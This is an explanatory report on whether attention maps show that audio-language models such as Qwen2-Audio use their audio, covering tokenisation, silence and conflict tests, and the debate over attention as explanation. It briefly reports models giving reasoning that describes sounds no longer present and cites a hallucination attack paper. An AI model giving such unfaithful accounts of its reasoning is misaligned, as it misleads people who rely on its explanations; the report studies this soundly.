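# Attention maps as evidence that audio-language models use their audio, and the limits of attention as an explanation

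## Audio-language models and what an attention map records

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound and text as input and writes text about the sound. A user might supply a recording of a phone call, a street scene or a piano piece and type a question about it. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the typical system into three components: an encoder that turns sound into vectors, a projector that fits those vectors to the language model, and the language model itself, usually already trained on large amounts of text.

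A correct answer from an audio-language model does not prove that the model used the recording. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya, 2026) describes a failure called text dominance, in which a model follows the prompt or its language habits even though the audio contains decisive evidence. This problem is why attention weights are of interest. The network computes these numbers on every run, and they determine how strongly each position in its input draws on each other position. An attention map displays some of them, often as a heat map with time along one axis. Whether the map can be read as a record of what the model listened to depends first on what the weights are, and therefore on how sound enters the model.

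### From waveform to audio tokens

Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, turns sound into tokens in the usual way. According to *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the system resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second and converts it into a mel-spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands. Each column of the table covers 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one, so there are 100 columns a second. The encoder, which starts from the weights of the speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, halves that rate, and a pooling layer halves it again, leaving one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound. These vectors are the audio tokens, and unlike text tokens they have no entries in a vocabulary, though some other models do convert sound into discrete codes.

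The connector, which Luo and colleagues call a projector and others call an adapter, converts each vector to the width of the language model's word vectors. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, that width is 3,584 numbers per position, according to *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026).

Developers choose how much sound one token covers. Mistral's paper *Voxtral* (2025) compares 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 tokens a second. The lowest rate raised word error on French speech by more than one percentage point, and the developers chose 12.5, or 80 milliseconds per token. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) also reports 80 milliseconds, while *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports a lower rate of 6.25 vectors a second. At that rate, one column of an attention map covers 160 milliseconds, long enough for a short syllable.

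The time label on a column is also only approximate. Voxtral's encoder has its own attention layers, which run in both directions over 30-second chunks, so the vector for second 4 can contain information from second 20. Qwen2.5-Omni limits this mixing to two-second blocks (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2025). One could also map the encoder's attention (Whisper large-v3 has 32 layers with 20 heads each, according to *Whisper-AuT*, 2026), but those maps would show how parts of the audio combine before any text is present. They are also a poor guide to the language model's attention to the audio. Park, Li and Qiu (2026), in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, compared the encoder's ranking of audio tokens with the language model's on seven models and found rank correlations between .08 and .31, where 1 would mean the same order. "Attention map"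 here means a map of the language model's attention.

The link between attention and time is weaker still in *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which keeps both Whisper and the language model frozen and trains only a connector between them. In the connector, 64 learned query vectors gather content from four of Whisper's layers. Each of the 64 resulting tokens can draw on any part of the encoder's output, so a heat map over them has no time axis. When a detector finds speech in the input, Whisper also transcribes it, and the system appends the transcript to the audio representation as ordinary text embeddings. A large weight on "the audio" in this model may therefore be a weight on the transcript.

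### The models that researchers can open

Most research on attention in this field uses a handful of open models. Besides those above, these include Audio Flamingo 3, which NVIDIA and the University of Maryland built on an encoder adapted from Whisper (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Audio Flamingo 3*).

| Model | Sound per audio token | Audio tokens for 30 seconds | Language model inside |
|---|---|---|---|
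| Qwen2-Audio | 40 ms | 750 | Qwen-7B |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 40 ms | 750 | Qwen2.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 40 ms | 750 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Voxtral | 80 ms | 375 | Ministral 3B or Mistral Small 3.1 24B |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | no fixed span | 64, plus a transcript if there is speech | Llama 3.1 8B |

Researchers are also studying newer open models. *Direct or Mediated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses Audio Flamingo Next, MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni.

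This work leaves out closed models because outside researchers can't see their attention weights. The weights exist only inside the running network, and a commercial service that receives a recording returns only the answer. Goel and colleagues, in their comparison of systems, mark GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 as closed in model, data and code. Nobody outside the companies can check whether findings about attention in the open models carry over to these systems.

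### Inserted tokens and cross-attention

All five models in the table put the audio tokens into the same sequence as the text. *PAL* (Alex, Suharitdamrong and colleagues, 2025) gives the order in its own baseline of this design as system prompt, audio, user prompt, response. Researchers usually add up attention over these four groups, which they call system, audio, instruction and generated tokens. An attention map of such a model is a square with one row and one column per position, and the audio appears as a block of adjacent columns. When the input is video, Qwen2.5-Omni alternates picture and sound in two-second pieces, so the audio columns are no longer all adjacent.

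Audio Flamingo 2, the predecessor of Audio Flamingo 3, keeps its audio vectors outside the text sequence. *Audio Flamingo 2* (2025) describes extra cross-attention layers in which text positions attend to these vectors. A map of one of these layers has text positions as rows and audio vectors as columns. Each row sums to one across audio vectors alone, so the audio share (the part of a query's attention that goes to audio) is 100 percent for every word and cannot show whether the model favours text. A gate scales the result before it joins the text stream, which partly replaces the competition between tokens in the inserted design.

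Some designs fall in between. In one variant, Alex and colleagues keep the audio out of the first four layers, so maps of those layers have no audio columns. In another, they feed the audio vectors in again at each layer's attention and discard them immediately afterwards, and performance stayed level or improved. The decoder in *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) takes one step per 80 milliseconds of incoming sound, so there is no block of audio ahead of the text to sum attention over. Measurements of "attention to audio" in these systems are therefore hard to compare with those from Qwen2-Audio.

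### How one row of weights arises

The language model holds one vector for each position in the sequence. Each layer adds two updates to each vector, first from an attention step and then from a feed-forward step that handles every position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for each possible next token.

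An attention step consists of several heads working in parallel, 32 in each of the 32 layers of Qwen2-Audio. For each position $i$, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$A[i,j] = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A[i,j] = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i,$$

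where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The exponential-and-divide operation is the softmax, and it makes each row sum to one. The zero for later positions is the causal mask, which keeps a position from drawing on anything that comes after it. The head then forms the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_{j \le i} A[i,j]\, v_j$, and a further matrix maps the result back into the residual stream at position $i$.

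Take a sequence of five tokens, one system token, two audio tokens and two instruction tokens, and compute the row of the last one. Suppose $d = 4$ and the products of its query with the five keys are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 14.83, and the weights come to

| | System | Audio 1 | Audio 2 | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
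|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | .50 | .18 | .07 | .18 | .07 |

The audio share of this row is .25. Now raise the system token's score from 2 to 3 and leave the rest alone. The audio share drops to .14, although the match between the query and the audio is exactly what it was. Weights are relative, and a drop in attention to audio can come entirely from another token. (The opening token of a prompt often does take a large weight while contributing little content, in which case researchers call it an attention sink.)

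The exponential in the formula is never zero, so every position after the recording gives every audio token some weight, and the bare statement that a model "attends to the audio" is true of any run. Attention is also the only operation in these layers that moves content between positions. In the inserted design, a recording can therefore influence the words of an answer only through attention weights somewhere in the network, which is a good reason to study them. But the content that moves also depends on the value vectors. By the middle layers, the vector at an audio position combines the encoder's output for those 40 milliseconds with updates from earlier positions.

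### What comes first in the prompt

With the usual order of tokens, the causal mask limits what each position can attend to. Audio positions can attend to the system prompt and earlier audio. Instruction positions can attend to the system prompt, all the audio, and earlier words of the instruction. Generated tokens can attend to everything before them.

When the question follows the audio, the audio positions receive no information from the question. Their attention to one another is the same whether the user asks about the speaker's mood or about the dog in the background. Park and colleagues use this to decide which audio tokens to discard before the question arrives. The rows of an attention map that belong to audio positions therefore can't show whether a model searches a recording for the answer, because only rows from the instruction onwards can depend on the question.

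Even the last rows of the prompt may depend on the question less than one would expect. Park and colleagues used the last eight rows in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni to select the quarter of audio tokens that received the most attention. The sets selected for different questions about the same passage had an overlap of .71 (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either), compared with .14 for random sets of the same size.

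When a question is spoken, it also consists of audio tokens, so attention to "the audio" mixes attention to the evidence with attention to the instruction. This can happen in Qwen2-Audio's voice-chat mode, which has no typed input. Chu and colleagues give the example of a clip with keyboard noise followed by a voice asking what the sound is.

The mask also affects any map that sums over many rows. More positions can attend to an early audio token than to a late one, so the early token's column collects more weight for that reason alone. Park and colleagues found that, in the same model, tokens later in the clip tend to receive less attention from audio positions, with a rank correlation of −.485.

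### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A run has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, and each head produces a full triangle of attention weights, with one row per prompt position. In the second, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token adds one row per head, and the model normally reuses the stored keys and values of all earlier positions. The representations at the audio positions no longer change during this phase.

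The border between the phases matters because the last row of the prompt produces the first token of the answer. Glazer and colleagues test their models on multiple-choice questions and take whichever option letter has the highest score at that position, before any generation, so each head has only one row to examine for that decision. A transcription gives a new row for every token. Audio Flamingo 3 can also write out some reasoning before it answers, and the final answer can then draw on the model's own description of the sound, several sentences back, with little direct attention to the recording.

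Zhang and colleagues name the routes that this arrangement allows. Content can pass directly from audio tokens to generated tokens, or it can pass from audio tokens to prompt tokens during prefill and from there to generated tokens. A map made only from the rows of generated tokens covers the direct route but misses audio content that the prompt tokens picked up earlier.

### One picture out of 300 million numbers

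The full record of attention in a run is an array with four indices: layer, head, query position and key position. For a 30-second clip in Qwen2-Audio with 50 tokens of text around it, the sequence has 800 positions. The mask permits 320,400 weights in each head, or about 328 million across all 1,024 heads. Published figures don't show the whole array. Whoever makes a map chooses a slice of it, or a sum or average over parts of it.

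The first choice is which query rows to use, and two measures that are both called "attention to audio" can use completely different ones. Glazer and colleagues use only the row of the final prompt position and add up its weights on the audio tokens for each head separately. Park and colleagues' main measure uses the rows of the audio positions themselves and sums over all layers and heads. Because of the token order, a question that comes after the audio cannot affect this measure. The measure suits their purpose of shortening the input, but it would not help determine whether an answer relies on the recording.

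The choice of layer matters about as much. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Omni, Park and colleagues ranked audio tokens by the attention they receive from the answer, once up to layer 2 and once over all 48 layers. The two rankings agreed at only .39, so a map of an early layer and a map of the sum over all layers would highlight different moments in the same clip.

Averaging over heads also hides how they differ. If one head gives 90 percent of its attention to the audio and another gives 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, the same as for two heads that each split their attention evenly. Partly for this reason, Glazer and colleagues keep the 1,024 heads separate and single out the 20 whose attention to audio is most closely associated with whether the model answers correctly. Rescaling also removes information. Park and colleagues standardise the weights within each clip because they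 only need to rank tokens against one another. The rescaled map keeps its peaks in the same places but no longer shows how much total attention the clip received.

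## What it means for an answer to depend on the audio

In this report, a model uses its audio when its output depends on what the recording contains. That is, the output would have been different if the recording had lacked the relevant content and the question and everything else had stayed the same. To test this, researchers need at least two runs that differ only in the recording. Their result depends on what they replace the recording with (silence, noise, another clip) and on what they count as the output. A model may keep the same answer while its score for that answer drops sharply, so comparing scores can reveal a dependence that comparing answers misses.

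People who call an answer "grounded" in the audio may mean any of four things:

- Removing the audio changes the output.
- Changing the content of the audio changes the output in the right way.
- The answer is correct.
- The reasons that the model gives cite the sound that mattered.

### How the four claims come apart

MMAU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark for speech, sound and music, includes a question about the source of the moo sound in a recording. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* that the word "moo" gives the answer away. A model could therefore correctly pick the cow without the recording. A model can also depend on the recording and still be wrong, for example if it labels every cello a viola.

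An output can also change in response to audio that is irrelevant to the question. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) added five seconds of silence to written arithmetic problems. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni solved 79.15 percent of them with or without the silence, but about 10 percent of its answers switched between right and wrong.

A correct answer may depend mostly on something other than the relevant sound, even if removing that sound makes the model less confident in the answer. In *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, Zhang, Li and Du (2026) mixed known sounds so that they could delete them one at a time. One mixture contained door creaks and footsteps, and the question was whether a creaking door was present. Their score is the log-probability of "present" minus that of "absent". Qwen3-Omni-30B answered correctly, with a score of 3.63 on the full mixture.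 Deleting the door creaks lowered the score to 2.87, while deleting the footsteps lowered it to 0.88.

Across eight models, 6.3 percent of 18,911 correct answers failed the ordering test, meaning that the version of the audio without the queried sound scored at least as high as some version that contained it. A check that deleted only the queried sound would have missed 42.5 percent of these failures. A simpler error was more common. In 27.3 percent of the correct cases, the model still answered "present" after the sound was removed.

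Deleting or replacing a sound also disturbs the waveform, and that alone might change an answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Changes*, control for this by replacing a sound event with another of the same class, which should not change the answer, or with one of a different class. Both edits use the same interval, loudness estimate and crossfade. Across 600 synthetic soundscapes and three models, different-class edits changed answers more often than same-class edits, by 49.7 to 60.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models respond to what a sound is, at least for single events in synthetic scenes.

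A model's stated reasons need a separate test. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, had two models reason step by step, then replaced the recording with silence and repeated the prompt. Another language model rated how similar the two chains of reasoning were, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). On MMAU, the reasoning version of Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.65 and often described sounds that were no longer there. Qwen2.5-Omni frequently wrote that it could detect no audible signal. It scored 2.35 on questions about animal sounds but 3.39 on MMAU, not far below Audio Flamingo 3. Some of the similarity may arise because both chains discuss the same question. Still, a plausible description of absent sounds can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

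### Removing or swapping the recording

The commonest test is the silence run, which repeats the same prompt with silence in place of the recording, ideally of equal length. He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, turn it into a formula for multiple-choice questions:

$$AC = \mathbb{I}[\hat{y}(a, q, O) = y] - \mathbb{I}[\hat{y}(\mathbf{0}, q, O) = y]$$

Here $a$ is the recording, $\mathbf{0}$ is 30 seconds of silence, $q$ the question, $O$ the options, $y$ the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ the model's choice. Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. A result of 1 means the model was right only with the recording, and −1 means it was right only with silence. A result of 0 is ambiguous because the model may have given the same answer both times or two different wrong answers, and in the second case its output did depend on the audio.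 With silence, five models averaged 49.8 percent accuracy on the 1,000-question version of MMAU, compared with 25.5 percent for guessing.

The encoder turns silence into audio tokens, as it does any other sound, and the arithmetic experiment shows that those tokens can disturb an answer. Foo and colleagues therefore leave the audio out altogether. But a run without audio tokens produces an attention map with no audio columns to compare with those in the original map.

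On MMAU, the choice between silence and no audio hardly affects average accuracy. Qwen2-Audio scores 38.8 percent with silence in He and colleagues' test and 38.3 percent with no audio in Foo and colleagues', and Qwen2.5-Omni scores 48.5 and 48.7. The gap is larger on MMAR, a benchmark that requires more reasoning, where Qwen2-Audio scores 33.1 percent with silence and 26.0 with no audio, and Qwen2.5-Omni scores 32.4 and 41.3. The two groups assume different chance levels for MMAR (29.3 and 25 percent), so differences in scoring may explain part of the gap.

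Foo and colleagues ran eight models on three benchmarks and also tested the text-only language models from which they were built. The averages are:

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Original text model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MMAU-Pro (multiple choice) | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 25.9% |

Foo and colleagues summarise this by saying that the models keep 60 to 72 percent of their full score without audio, but that share includes answers that were right by chance. If we subtract the chance score from the scores with and without audio, the models keep about 45 percent of their advantage over chance on MMAU, 29 percent on MMAR and 42 percent on MMAU-Pro, which are still large fractions. They also do better without audio than the text models they came from, so training on audio questions seems to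 have improved their guesses from text.

The averages hide large differences between models and between types of question. Without the audio, Audio Flamingo 3's score on MMAU falls only from 75.0 to 60.9 percent, whereas DeSTA2.5-Audio's falls from 65.2 to 28.1 percent, close to chance. Removing the audio lowers scores by 27.7 points on MMAU's speech questions but by 2.9 points on MMAU-Pro's sound questions.

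Foo and colleagues also cut each clip into two to five equal pieces. Of the questions that a model answered correctly only with audio, all but 3.0 to 4.2 percent could be answered correctly from a single piece. This test is lenient, because success on any one piece counts and some successes may be luck. But it suggests that most of these questions can be answered from a short stretch of sound.

Replacing the audio with an unrelated recording avoids the artificiality of silence, but the new clip may contain sounds that favour a wrong option. *Mizar* (2026) reports both tests on the same questions for a small model of the same name. The model's accuracy on MMAU fell by 8.23 points with silence and by 9.24 points with an unrelated recording from the same domain.

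A model's accuracy without audio also depends on how the test's wrong options are written. *Are you really listening?* (2025) reports that text-only models outperformed audio-language models on existing benchmarks of music questions. After its authors redesigned the wrong options to make listening necessary, text-only models scored at chance, and so did audio-language models that received noise.

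### When the text contradicts the audio

A conflict test leaves the recording in place and adds text that disagrees with it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *When Audio and Text Disagree*, built a benchmark of 3,000 such samples on everyday sounds, emotion in speech, and vocal noises such as coughs. They paired each clip with a true description, a false one and an unrelated one. The prompt warned that the description might be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant. Accuracy on questions about everyday sounds was as follows for three of the seven models:

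| Model | Audio only | True description | False description | Unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 87.8% | 100.0% | 1.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 87.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 75.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 68.0% | 90.4% | 35.3% | 57.5% |

This is an extreme form of text dominance. The false descriptions contradict the correct answer (for a clip with voices, one might read "There are no people speaking"), so a model that repeats the description will get nearly everything wrong. The recording does influence the same two Qwen models when no description competes with it, since they then answer almost nine in ten questions correctly from the audio. The conflict test therefore shows only which source a model follows when the two disagree.

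One could also object that the prompt never tells the models to prefer the recording, and a description can be reasonable evidence. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, removes that excuse. His 57,602 test items in eight languages pair a spoken sentence with a transcript in which one element is wrong, such as a number. The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and instructs the model to answer from what it hears. Billa measures text dominance as the share of valid answers that follow the text:

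$$TDR = \frac{\text{followed text}}{\text{followed text} + \text{followed audio}}$$

When the transcript contradicted the recording, Qwen2-Audio followed the transcript 63.2 percent of the time, GPT-4o 23.2 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 16.6 percent. Misheard speech cannot explain all of these errors, since Gemini answered 97.2 percent of the questions correctly from the recording alone. Billa then replaced the recording with a machine transcript of it, so the conflict was between two texts. Gemini chose the wrong text 1.6 percent of the time and GPT-4o 0.9 percent. Both models could follow the instruction when the reliable source was also text.

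The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often Gemini followed the text. On the English and Japanese items, requiring it to transcribe the speech first raised the rate from 19.0 to 33 percent, while describing the transcript as deliberately corrupted cut it to 3.8 percent. So the model could use the spoken content in many cases where it had followed the text.

Text dominance also appears in other kinds of conflict. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) finds it in a balanced test that puts the audio before the text in some prompts and after it in others. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) reports an average text dominance rate of .78 across six models when the conflict involves tone of voice, the speaker's identity or sarcasm. The question can also mislead a model. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks built around sounds that were not in the recording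 succeeded 95.35 percent of the time against Audio Flamingo 3 and 79.65 percent against Gemini 3 Pro.

### What a change in the output cannot locate

All of these tests treat the model as a black box. If replacing the audio with silence changes an answer, the answer depended on something about the audio tokens, but the result does not show which tokens, layers or heads were involved. It also does not distinguish audio information that reaches the generated words directly from information that first passes through the prompt tokens.

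An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. In the moo example, the word in the question and the cow in the recording are each enough to produce the right answer. Removing the recording therefore doesn't change the answer, even if the model relied on the sound in the normal run. Testing only the output may not show whether the model ignored the recording or used it without needing it.

Wang, Deng and colleagues trained classifiers on Qwen2-Audio's hidden states, the vectors that its layers produce, to tell prompts with false descriptions of the audio from prompts with true ones. At layer 32 the best classifier was right 98.0 percent of the time. They conclude that the model registers the conflict between a false description and the audio internally but does not act on it. However, true and false descriptions also differ in wording, and a classifier might detect that difference without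 any information from the audio. Even if the hidden states do encode the conflict, that would not show that the conflict affects the answer.

### From a map to a claim about use

Attention maps seem to supply what the output tests lack, because they display particular layers, heads and moments in the recording. Some developers already treat attention as something to adjust. Luo and colleagues list "attention rebalancing" among the methods for making models rely on acoustic evidence. But a map contains only weights, and getting from those weights to the claim that a model used its audio takes four steps:

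1. The reported share is a fair summary of the model's attention to the audio.
2. An attention weight measures how much information moves.
3. The information that moves along the displayed path affects the answer.
4. The attended stretch of the recording holds the sound that the answer reports.

Suppose a user asks which instrument plays the solo in a jazz recording and the model answers "trumpet". A map shows 40 percent of the attention on the audio, with a peak at second 12. The inference fails at step 1 if the 40 percent is an average over layers that differ widely, or if it comes from rows that have little to do with the answer.

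Even if the share is fair, a large weight at second 12 doesn't guarantee that much information moves from there, because the value vector at that position might be close to zero or nearly the same for every instrument. Step 2 therefore requires evidence about the value vector's content as well as the weight.

Information about the trumpet might also reach the residual stream without affecting the answer. Later layers might produce "trumpet" even without that information, because it is the most likely option for a jazz solo. To test step 3, a researcher has to interfere with the path and see whether the answer, or at least its score, changes.

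Step 4 concerns what is in the recording. Second 12 might contain a drum fill, with the trumpet entering later, and the encoder's mixing can blur the timing further. The first three steps, if they hold, support the claim that the audio affected the output, but the fourth is needed to connect that effect to the right sound. Even if all four hold, the answer could still be wrong, because the instrument might be a cornet.

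If any step fails, the inference does not hold, but that does not show that the model ignored the recording. The audio may have affected the answer through a head, layer or prompt token that the map leaves out.

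## The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who study text models have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a prediction. The disagreement concerns steps 2 and 3 of the inference above, that is, whether a large weight on a word means that content from that word reached the output and affected it. The early experiments used small models, most with a single attention layer, in which a researcher can change the weights directly and see how the prediction changes. But some of the disagreement was about what an explanation has to achieve.

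### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that many earlier papers had conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An attention map that peaks when the trumpet enters is a plausible explanation for the answer "trumpet", because a human listener would point to the same moment. But it may not be faithful, because the model may have guessed the answer from the word "jazz" in the question.

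Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlighted words played no part in the model's decisions. So neither users' performance nor their opinion of a heat map is evidence of its faithfulness.

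Researchers who test faithfulness have to assume something about what counts as the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg find three such assumptions in the literature:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

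All three are open to doubt. Independence fails for the moo question, where either the word or the recording is enough to answer it. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will nearly always find a case where it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing.

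### Comparing, shuffling and replacing weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two requirements for a faithful attention map. The weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They argue that if a very different set of weights gives the same prediction, a map of those weights explains the prediction just as well as the original map does.

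Their main model reads a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that passes over the words in both directions and produces one vector $h_t$ per word. An attention layer assigns each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the final layer's parameters and $\sigma$ for its output function. Each $h_t$ can contain information about any word in the text. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained a simpler model in which the vector for a word depends on that word alone. They used seven text-classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another.

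They tested the first requirement by comparing attention with two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They scored agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of .37 means the rankings agree on about 68 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The table gives mean values for six of the tasks, with a range where the means differ between the two predicted classes.

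| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | .37 | .30–.31 | .65–.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | .08–.13 | .05–.14 | .65–.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | .38–.47 | .38–.44 | .68 |
| Type of anemia in hospital records | .42–.43 | .42–.44 | .81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | .20 | .16 | .48 |
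| Questions with two supporting facts (bAbI 2) | .17 | .11 | .84 |

The low correlations may partly reflect noise, because a long text has many irrelevant words whose order means little. The two researchers, Jain and Wallace, accept this but point out that noise should have lowered the other correlations too. The gradient and leave-one-out measures still agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than .2 on average, and attention's correlations were much higher in the simpler model. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM is the cause. Each vector it passes to the attention layer may contain content from the whole text, but the heat map shows that vector's weight over a single word.

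However, agreement between methods is a questionable standard when nobody knows which method is right. Neely and colleagues compared several explanation methods in 2021 on a BiLSTM and a small transformer, and concluded that researchers should not judge methods by their agreement unless they have a ground truth. The gradient and leave-one-out at least have a definite meaning, since both describe how the output responds to changes in the input.

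To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and changed only the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, whose attention map highlighted the word "waste", the median change was .006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was similarly small for many texts in their datasets, even where one word had originally received a large weight.

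They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative $\tilde{\alpha}$ to the original weights $\hat{\alpha}$, the problem is

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \big|\hat{y}_c(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}_c(\hat{\alpha})\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $c$ runs over the possible outputs. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and about .69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. Jain and Wallace set $\epsilon$ to .01 for classification and .05 for question answering. For many texts the search came close to the maximum of .69. In the film review it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at .01, which is strongly negative.

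The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output substantially, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in a hospital record are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the prediction fails if the model doesn't attend to them. Attention may therefore be more informative when the evidence is concentrated in a few places, as with a single dog bark in a quiet recording.

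### Erasing the largest weights

The model did not produce the constructed weights and perhaps never would. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, stayed closer to the trained model by setting chosen attention weights to zero, rescaling the others to sum to one, and running the rest of the network. They also set a lower standard than Jain and Wallace, asking only whether a weight indicates the importance of the vector that enters the attention layer, regardless of which words that vector draws on.

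They began with classifiers that sorted texts into five or ten classes, and removed either the item with the largest weight or a random item. Removing the largest-weight item nearly always changed the output more than removing the random one, and most of the exceptions were near-ties. But the two effects were often almost equal even when the weights differed by 0.4. In models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 percent of cases. The evidence in these texts may be redundant, since a question about sport can contain several sentences that each reveal its topic. In that case, deleting one sentence at a time would understate the importance of all of them.

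Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items cumulatively, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They ranked items by attention weight, at random, and by gradient, which here measures how sensitive the decision is to each attention weight. The attention ranking often needed fewer removals than the random one, but frequently needed more than the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. Some models' predictions did not change until nearly every item had been removed.

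The encoder mattered here too. The class changed late with a recurrent encoder that runs over the whole text, earlier when each vector could draw only on two neighbours on either side, and earliest with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention was generally at least as good a guide as the gradient. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that mixing before the attention layer is a large part of the problem.

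### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation results convincing and focus their reply on the second requirement. They first object that the model computes attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, and that Jain and Wallace broke this link by inserting new weights separately for each text. Jain and Wallace's experiment shows that the last layer can give nearly the same prediction with other weights, but not that any trained model would produce those weights.

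The second objection is that attention may be one of several valid explanations rather than the only one. A binary classifier reduces its input to a single number, and an average IMDb review has 179 tokens. Many different weightings of 179 terms give the same number, so it is unsurprising that alternative weights exist, but the model still computed one particular set. Jain and Wallace partly anticipated this objection and concede that several explanations may be valid, though they would then want the model to highlight all of them.

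In the first of four tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter train the classifier with all attention weights fixed at the same value. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was only slightly lower than with learned attention on the two news tasks (.960 versus .964 and .934 versus .942). On diabetes it fell from .775 to .706. Shuffling a model's attention weights is unlikely to matter if the model does just as well without learned attention, so the news tasks provide no evidence for or against attention as an explanation. Without them, there is less evidence that attention fails the second requirement, but the results on diabetes, anemia and IMDb remain.

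The next test trains the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much its attention maps vary by chance. On short film-review sentences (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, SST), the maps changed little. For hospital records without a diabetes diagnosis, they already varied widely, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace constructed for these records are less impressive. This variation also gives users of attention maps some reason for caution, because the map from one trained model for these records might have looked quite different after another training run.

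For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the first model's. The adversary has much less freedom than a separate search on each text, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. Still, on four tasks, adversaries whose weights had an average JSD of .41 to .51 from the original made predictions that differed from the original by only .014 to .036 on average, and were about as accurate. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that alternative weights exist but call the size of the effect in the earlier paper considerably exaggerated.

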